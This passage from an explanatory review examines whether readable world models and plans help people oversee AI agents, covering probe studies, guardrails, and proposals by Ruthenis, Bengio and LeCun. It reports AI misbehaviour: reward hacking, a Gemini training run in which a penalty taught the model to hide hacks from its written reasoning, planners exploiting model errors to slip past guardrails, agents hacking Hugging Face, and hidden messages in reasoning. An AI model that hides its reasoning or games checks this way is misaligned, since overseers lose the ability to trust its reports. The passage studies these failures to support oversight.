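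They also ran DRC and IMPALA forward for five steps in a world model trained alongside each agent. When the world model was accurate, these forecasts predicted behaviour even better than the plans of MuZero and Thinker did. An overseer who only wants to know what the agent will do may therefore find a good forecast more useful than the agent's own plan.

The researchers also made the world model less reliable by shrinking it, by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions, and by displaying the player's character slightly out of place. Predictions of the next five actions, however, generally worsened more when they came from forecasts than from plans. A planning agent tends to follow its plan even if the plan contains mistakes, whereas a policy running in a faulty simulation reaches unfamiliar states and may behave strangely. On the question about the blue square, neither method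 was consistently more robust.

The comparison is incomplete because the researchers never ran MuZero or Thinker forward in a simulation, so the plans and the forecasts come from different agents. All the tests used one game, and those with degraded models used only one trained agent of each kind. The 87% result came from a network trained on up to 50,000 recorded moves. A person reading the same plan might do better or much worse.

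### Plans inside a network

Chung and colleagues could not tell whether DRC's internal activity contained a plan or just a convenient summary of the board. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* settled this for one DRC agent that plays Sokoban. Its researchers trained probes to predict two things about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

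When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though some had gaps. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent replaced some that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately, which suggests that the agent used the extra time to improve its plan.

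The researchers then edited the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along either kind of route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probes' directions to the agent's internal activity to mark the short route as "never" and point the agent towards the long one. The agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81%, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited. Random edits of similar size had the same effect in 4% to 34% of levels.

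This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone, because each edit was meant to produce one specific change in behaviour and usually did. The edits also worked far better than most of those in *RolloutFaith*, which tried to correct predicted states. But the researchers designed the levels around two clear routes, and they repeated part of the edit at every step.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that an overseer may not need probes. They studied another DRC agent, whose internal state consists of 96 grids, called channels, that match the layout of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from there. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other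 37 channels.

The connections between channels extend a route one square at a time and stop it at walls, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned transition model. They found similar channels in four other networks trained from different random starting points. But they could not explain 21 of the 96 channels, so an overseer reading this agent's plan might still miss something.

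An overseer could lay such a route over the camera image and see that it runs through a vase, even if the agent doesn't represent the vase. But this depends on Sokoban's squares lining up with positions in the network. The researchers also knew which moves were possible and could guess what a plan would look like. Researchers would have neither advantage with a robot arm in a kitchen. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also leaves open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

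### Do explanations help people?

In all these tests, researchers or trained networks did the reading. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a world model can help people without AI expertise. The paper added a *reverse world model* to DreamerV3. This model takes a later state and the action that led to it, and generates an image of the earlier state. If a person expected a different action, the system can show what the world would have had to look like for the agent to take it. For example, if the tabletop agent waited when somebody expected a push, the image might show the cube directly in front of the gripper.

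The researchers recruited 70 people online and divided them at random into two groups. Everyone watched four videos of an agent failing to make coffee, or making it inefficiently, in a simple game world with odd recipes that used ingredients such as lava. In each case, somebody had changed the agent's surroundings. Both groups also saw four snapshots from each video, and one group saw a generated image next to each snapshot. To say what had gone wrong, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. The table shows how many got both parts right:

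| What had changed | With generated images (37 people) | Without (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An unnecessary object was missing | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| A necessary object had moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Something blocked a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| A necessary object was missing | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The images more than doubled the success rate, and participants who saw them took about as long as the others. They also reported greater satisfaction and less mental effort.

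The task suited this kind of explanation unusually well. Singh and colleagues had trained each agent in a single unchanging layout so that any change would confuse it. The generated images therefore resembled the original layout, and participants could find the answer by comparing two pictures. The other group got no explanation, so we don't know whether a plain picture of the original layout would have worked as well. One of the four snapshots always showed the moment when the agent went off course, which an overseer would normally have to find without help.

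People who saw the images also reported more trust in the agent, although they had just watched it do badly four times. The study didn't measure whether they could tell when the agent deserved their trust. Participants also didn't have to predict the agent's next action or stop a harmful one, which is closer to an overseer's job. But the study did show that an entangled world model can produce explanations that people find useful, if it has a decoder.

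### The wrong paddle in Pong

The best-known example of a readable agent exposing a hidden problem involves no world model. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose policies people can read. A program lists the objects on the screen and their properties, and fixed formulas then calculate relationships such as the distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to play from these numbers, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action.

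The decision tree for Pong mostly compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The computer opponent always follows the ball with a short delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. The agent could play well by copying its opponent.

To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. The readable agent's score fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary deep-learning agents, which had picked up the same habit. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect an agent's decision, had not revealed the habit. They marked the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that plays properly.

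Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem simply by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The new agent could play with or without a visible opponent. The readable agents did at least as well as the ordinary ones on all nine Atari games tested. However, human experts had helped them by removing irrelevant information and, in some games, adding rewards. The list of objects also came from the emulator's memory rather than from the screen.

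A readable policy shows which facts trigger an action, but not what the action will lead to. A fully readable world model of Pong could have shown where the ball would go without revealing that the agent was following the other paddle. Someone might have discovered this by running the policy in the model with the opponent removed, but only if they had thought to try it.

### Would objects make plans easier to check?

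None of these studies compares how well people can audit the plans of object-centric and entangled agents, and such a comparison may not exist yet. Chung and colleagues compared different kinds of planning, and Singh and colleagues used only DreamerV3.

COMET and UniZero, two tree-search agents with similar training, would be a good pair to test. Researchers could show people one agent's search tree, ask them what the agent will do next and whether anything will break, and then compare their answers with what it does. Slots might make it easier to follow the vase along a branch. Both agents would need decoders of similar quality, since otherwise the test might only show which decoder produces better images.

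## Would a legible world model be enough to keep an agent in check?

Even if an overseer could look up and understand anything in an agent's world model, the agent might still be about to push the cube into the vase. Several AI safety researchers nevertheless think an explicit world model could contribute much to keeping an agent safe. Their proposals concern AI far more capable than the agents in earlier sections, so the case for and against them rests mostly on argument, with only a few experiments.

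### Reading the model and replacing the rest

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues in the 2023 post *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that if people could perfectly read and edit an AI's world model, they could make the AI reliably do what they want, even if its plans and values stayed opaque.

The argument starts from a difficulty with rewards. People care about the vase itself, but a training signal usually measures something easier, such as whether a camera shows an intact vase. An agent could earn the reward by holding a photograph of the vase up to the camera. If developers could find the part of the world model that represents the vase, they could define the goal in terms of the vase instead of the camera image.

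They could then retrain the agent to pursue that goal. Or they could keep only the world model and either train a new policy on it or write a search procedure for it by hand. The second option is stronger because it discards the old agent's values, so nobody has to interpret them.

Ruthenis gives two main reasons to expect a readable world model. One is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that the world favours certain ways of dividing it up, so different learners should arrive at similar concepts. The other is that many parts of a capable AI have to look things up in the same world model, which should force its entries into a consistent format. Anyone who worked out that format could read the whole model at once. Ruthenis sees less reason to expect plans to be readable, and no reason to expect it of the habits and values an AI picks up in training.

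The post acknowledges some evidence against a shared format. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then described the tower as being in Rome but didn't mention it when the conversation was about Rome, so it did not seem to keep its facts about Rome in one place. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have overlooked the shared model, that AI develops one only at a higher level of ability, or both.

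A simple agent may not have a world model at all. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, points out that a well-known 1970 theorem that good control requires a model can be satisfied trivially, because always taking the same action is enough for some tasks. "Always push" is such a policy on the tabletop. The theorem by Richens and colleagues, described earlier, has a stronger conclusion, but it applies only to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals.

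Even a perfectly readable model may leave out the vase if the reward doesn't depend on it, as value-equivalent models can. Ruthenis accepts that an AI would ignore facts that don't affect its decisions, as a self-driving car can ignore planes overhead, but argues that an AI with many different tasks would have to model nearly everything, because distant facts often turn out to matter to it. That may be true of a general household assistant, but the argument doesn't apply to a robot with one narrow job.

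In September 2025, Ruthenis went further in *Research Agenda*, proposing a readable world model with no agent attached. People would consult it for knowledge, such as better ways to align other AI. To build it, researchers would compress a large and varied body of data into the shortest description they could find, measuring length in a language people can read, such as Python. For example, a list of a thousand tabletop pushes contains thousands of positions, but the eight-line program shown earlier reproduces them from the starting positions and the actions. A neural network could do the same, but all its parameters would count towards the length. Ruthenis therefore expects the shortest description to consist of simple definitions built on one another.

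But the shortest description can be wrong, like the paddle rule that Dillies and colleagues' search produced for Pong. More varied data would rule out some of these mistakes. There is also no algorithm that can find the shortest program for every set of data, so researchers would have to settle for an approximation. Ruthenis hoped to finish in three to five years, but had barely started on one of the three main subproblems.

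### Checking actions against a model

Other researchers would leave the agent unreadable and check what it does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. Other people can then audit the proof. In the tabletop example, the model could be the eight-line program and the specification "the vase never goes past position 5". The verifier would reject three pushes and accept waiting.

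A legible world model is attractive because a model of the rules can be much simpler than a good policy. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a strong chess program may contain millions of unreadable numbers. Testers who never beat the program may still have missed a winning strategy, but a proof based on the rules could establish that no opponent can beat it within a given number of moves.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who also worked on that proposal, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build a system called Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another AI's action causes harm and block the action if the estimate is above a threshold. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

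Such a guardrail has to account for uncertainty about which theory of the world is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes searching for the most cautious theory that is still plausible given the evidence. In a simplified example, the guardrail assigns a probability of 90% to the theory that the vase is glued down and 10% to the theory that it is loose. Three pushes will break the vase if it is loose but not if it is glued down, so the average risk is 10%. If the guardrail includes every theory with a probability of at least 5%, its cautious estimate of the risk is 100% and it blocks the pushes. With a cutoff of 20%, it would exclude the loose-vase theory and estimate the risk at 0.

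Scientist AI may not be legible, at least at first. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks both for the world model and for drawing conclusions from it. People would then have to trust the estimates without being able to follow how the system reached them. *AI and World Models* suggests a different system, Engineer AI, which would prove a device safe when designing it. Non-AI software would check the proof.

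Yann LeCun would put the guardrails inside the planner. LeCun (2024) wants AI to be controllable and safe by design, without relying on fine-tuning (further training to adjust a trained model's behaviour). In LeCun's (2023) design, the agent predicts every state along a possible course of action, adds guardrail costs for those states to a cost for failing at the task, and chooses the actions with the lowest total.

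LeCun's design allows the agent to plan for either the average case or the worst case, and the choice can change what the agent does. Suppose the penalty is 1 for failing to deliver the cube and 10 for losing the vase, but a rim at the table's edge catches the vase 95% of the time. Three pushes have an average penalty of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than the penalty of 1 for waiting, so an agent planning for the average case pushes. An agent planning for the worst case waits, because the pushes could incur a penalty of 10.

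LeCun does not require the model to be readable either. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he favours predicting in an abstract representation that drops unpredictable details. A guardrail for the vase would have to recognise from the unlabelled numbers in that representation that the vase is falling, so it would face the same problems as a probe.

The closest experiments use language-model agents and a second language model that predicts the consequences of their actions. *SafePred* (2026) reports that guardrails with such predictions recognise long-term risks better than guardrails that only react. An analysis of its failures found that the guardrails were limited by their reasoning and by the safety policy they received. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), however, reports that giving the predictions more influence did not steadily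 improve safety. Using them to constrain the agent's actions could help, but the benefit varied between models and environments, the agents sometimes completed fewer tasks, and the running costs were much higher.

### Too large to read, or too weak to use?

Eight lines are enough to model a table with six positions, but a model of the whole world would be enormous. A commenter on Ruthenis's 2023 post suggested an AI whose world model consists of ordinary language, equations and code. Someone, apparently Ruthenis, replied that keeping such a model readable would make it "terabytes upon terabytes" of interconnected text, and that it would probably need too much computing power to work. One terabyte holds roughly 170 billion English words, about 1,300 years of nonstop reading for one person.

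*Research Agenda* answers that nobody would have to read the whole model. The model would be hierarchical, so a reader could start from any entry, follow the definitions down to familiar terms, and work back up. Ruthenis compares this to learning a vast codebase and new physics at the same time, which is hard but possible. People already do something similar when they understand a body in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells. Ruthenis takes people's ability to reason about their own world models as proof that a powerful world model can be readable.

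However, people can recognise a vase, or sense that it is about to tip, without being able to write down how they do it. Ruthenis concedes that parts of human world models may be accessible only to intuition, but considers them readable enough. They may not be readable enough for an overseer. A large image-recognition network translated into code might be millions of lines full of meaningless variable names, and hardly easier to check than the original network.

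A hierarchy also helps an overseer more with predicting what a push will do than with finding something the model omits. The overseer can predict the effects of a push by starting at the cube and following everything it touches, but an omitted object, like the rug in an earlier example, has no entry to start from.

Developers may also reject a readable model because it is too weak. As earlier sections showed, world models written as programs did well at board games but badly at pushing a block. Dalrymple and colleagues could reply that only the checking model has to be explicit, so the agent can be as strong and unreadable as its developers like. This is a good answer when the rules are simple, but in a kitchen the checking model has to predict how a strong agent's actions will affect everything in the room, including the people. A crude model will either block many harmless actions or approve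 some harmful ones.

The standalone model that Ruthenis proposes doesn't have to compete with agents, because it never acts. But it would have to contain or generate knowledge that people don't yet have, and nobody has shown that a symbolic model can do this.

### A clear model with the wrong goal

The eight-line program is readable and predicts the three pushes correctly, but an agent that uses it to earn the reward still knocks over the vase. A much more capable agent could form a catastrophic plan in the same way, even if people understood its whole architecture.

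A commenter under Ruthenis's 2023 post raised the related objection that two agents with the same concepts but different purposes will behave differently. The reply was that the post never claimed otherwise, since knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make anyone want to fill the world with paperclips. Developers would find the concept they want in the model and then build a new agent to pursue it.

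This answers the objection, but someone still has to choose the concept. "The vase is intact" is easy to choose, but a household robot needs something closer to "nothing has happened that the owner would mind". Another commenter was very optimistic about finding objects such as chairs in a world model but very pessimistic about finding "human values". A third pointed out that a model may contain several concepts that roughly match the human one, and that training affects which ones it lacks. Ruthenis agrees that human values may be too muddled to find and prefers narrower targets, such as following instructions as the speaker meant them. The argument also depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, as conceded in the reply.

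Guardrails have the same gap, because a proof that the vase stays on the table doesn't cover the rug unless the specification does. Amodei and colleagues' point about sockets and paint applies to specifications as much as to rewards. LeCun is more confident. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he calls recent incidents with AI agents "totally preventable", including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He blames badly designed containment and says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Better containment would help, but an agent can also break the vase while doing exactly what somebody asked.

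One advantage of a guardrail over inspecting the agent's reasoning is that it can block an action without knowing why the agent chose it. This matters because many agents have no explicit plan to read when they act, as the previous section found. A guardrail needs only the proposed action and a good enough model of its consequences.

### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A model that is right almost all the time can still fail badly once a planner uses it. Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 pushes that differ in speed and angle, and all of them break the vase. The model predicts this correctly for 999 pushes but wrongly predicts that the vase survives the other one. A planner looking for a push that delivers the cube and spares the vase will choose that one every time, whereas a robot choosing at random would pick it about once in 1,000 tries.

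More search makes this worse. Suppose every plan is really worth 0 and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted value averages about 1.5 among 10 plans, 2.5 among 100, and 3.9 among 10,000. This effect is called the *optimizer's curse*, and a commenter under Ruthenis's post listed overcoming it among the things an AI would need to do to be a good scientist. A guardrail has the same weakness if an agent can keep trying actions until one passes.

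One defence is to reject plans that look safe only under favourable assumptions, as in Bengio and colleagues' pessimistic theory and LeCun's worst-case planning. But this works only if at least one of the plausible theories predicts the harm. Models trained on the same recordings may share a mistake, as the earlier tests of disagreement showed.

An overseer can also compare each prediction with what happens and stop the agent when they differ. If the model wrongly predicts that the vase will stay at 4, the second push reveals the error, because the vase moves to 5. The vase is still standing on the table, so the overseer has time to prevent the third push. The overseer would get no such warning before a single hard shove.

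Legibility helps because a person can sometimes find a mistake, such as the missing walls in Bai's two-room program, before the agent acts. But the person has to notice the error before the planner uses it, and a planner may test thousands of plans in the time a person takes to read one page.

### What written reasoning shows about training

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. This reasoning is another legible record of a plan, and an accident at Google shows how training can spoil it. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for *reward hacking* (collecting reward through an unintended shortcut) accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

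During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone counting mentions would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026) give this as an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

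Developers could make the same mistake with a readable plan. Suppose training penalises an agent whenever its imagined rollout shows the vase falling. The agent would avoid the penalty equally well if it left the vase alone or if its world model changed so that the rollout no longer showed the fall.

To prevent this, developers can train the world model and its decoder only on how well they match real outcomes, and use the penalty only to choose between plans. Dreamer 4 already keeps its world model fixed while the policy practises. A policy could still learn to favour actions whose harm the fixed model fails to predict, so developers would be wise to reserve some checks for testing the finished agent.

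The comparison with written reasoning has limits. A language model can give an answer that doesn't follow from the reasoning it wrote, and there is no correct version of the reasoning to compare it with. If an agent searches an explicit model and carries out the resulting plan, the push it is about to make must appear in that plan. After the push, an observer can also easily check the agent's prediction that the vase would survive.

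The comparison fits DreamerV3 better, because its policy chooses actions without using the rollout that an overseer would read. It also fits the text-based world model suggested under Ruthenis's post. The commenter who replied there expected the wording to drift away from ordinary human concepts, and warned that the text could carry hidden messages even if people forced it to look readable.
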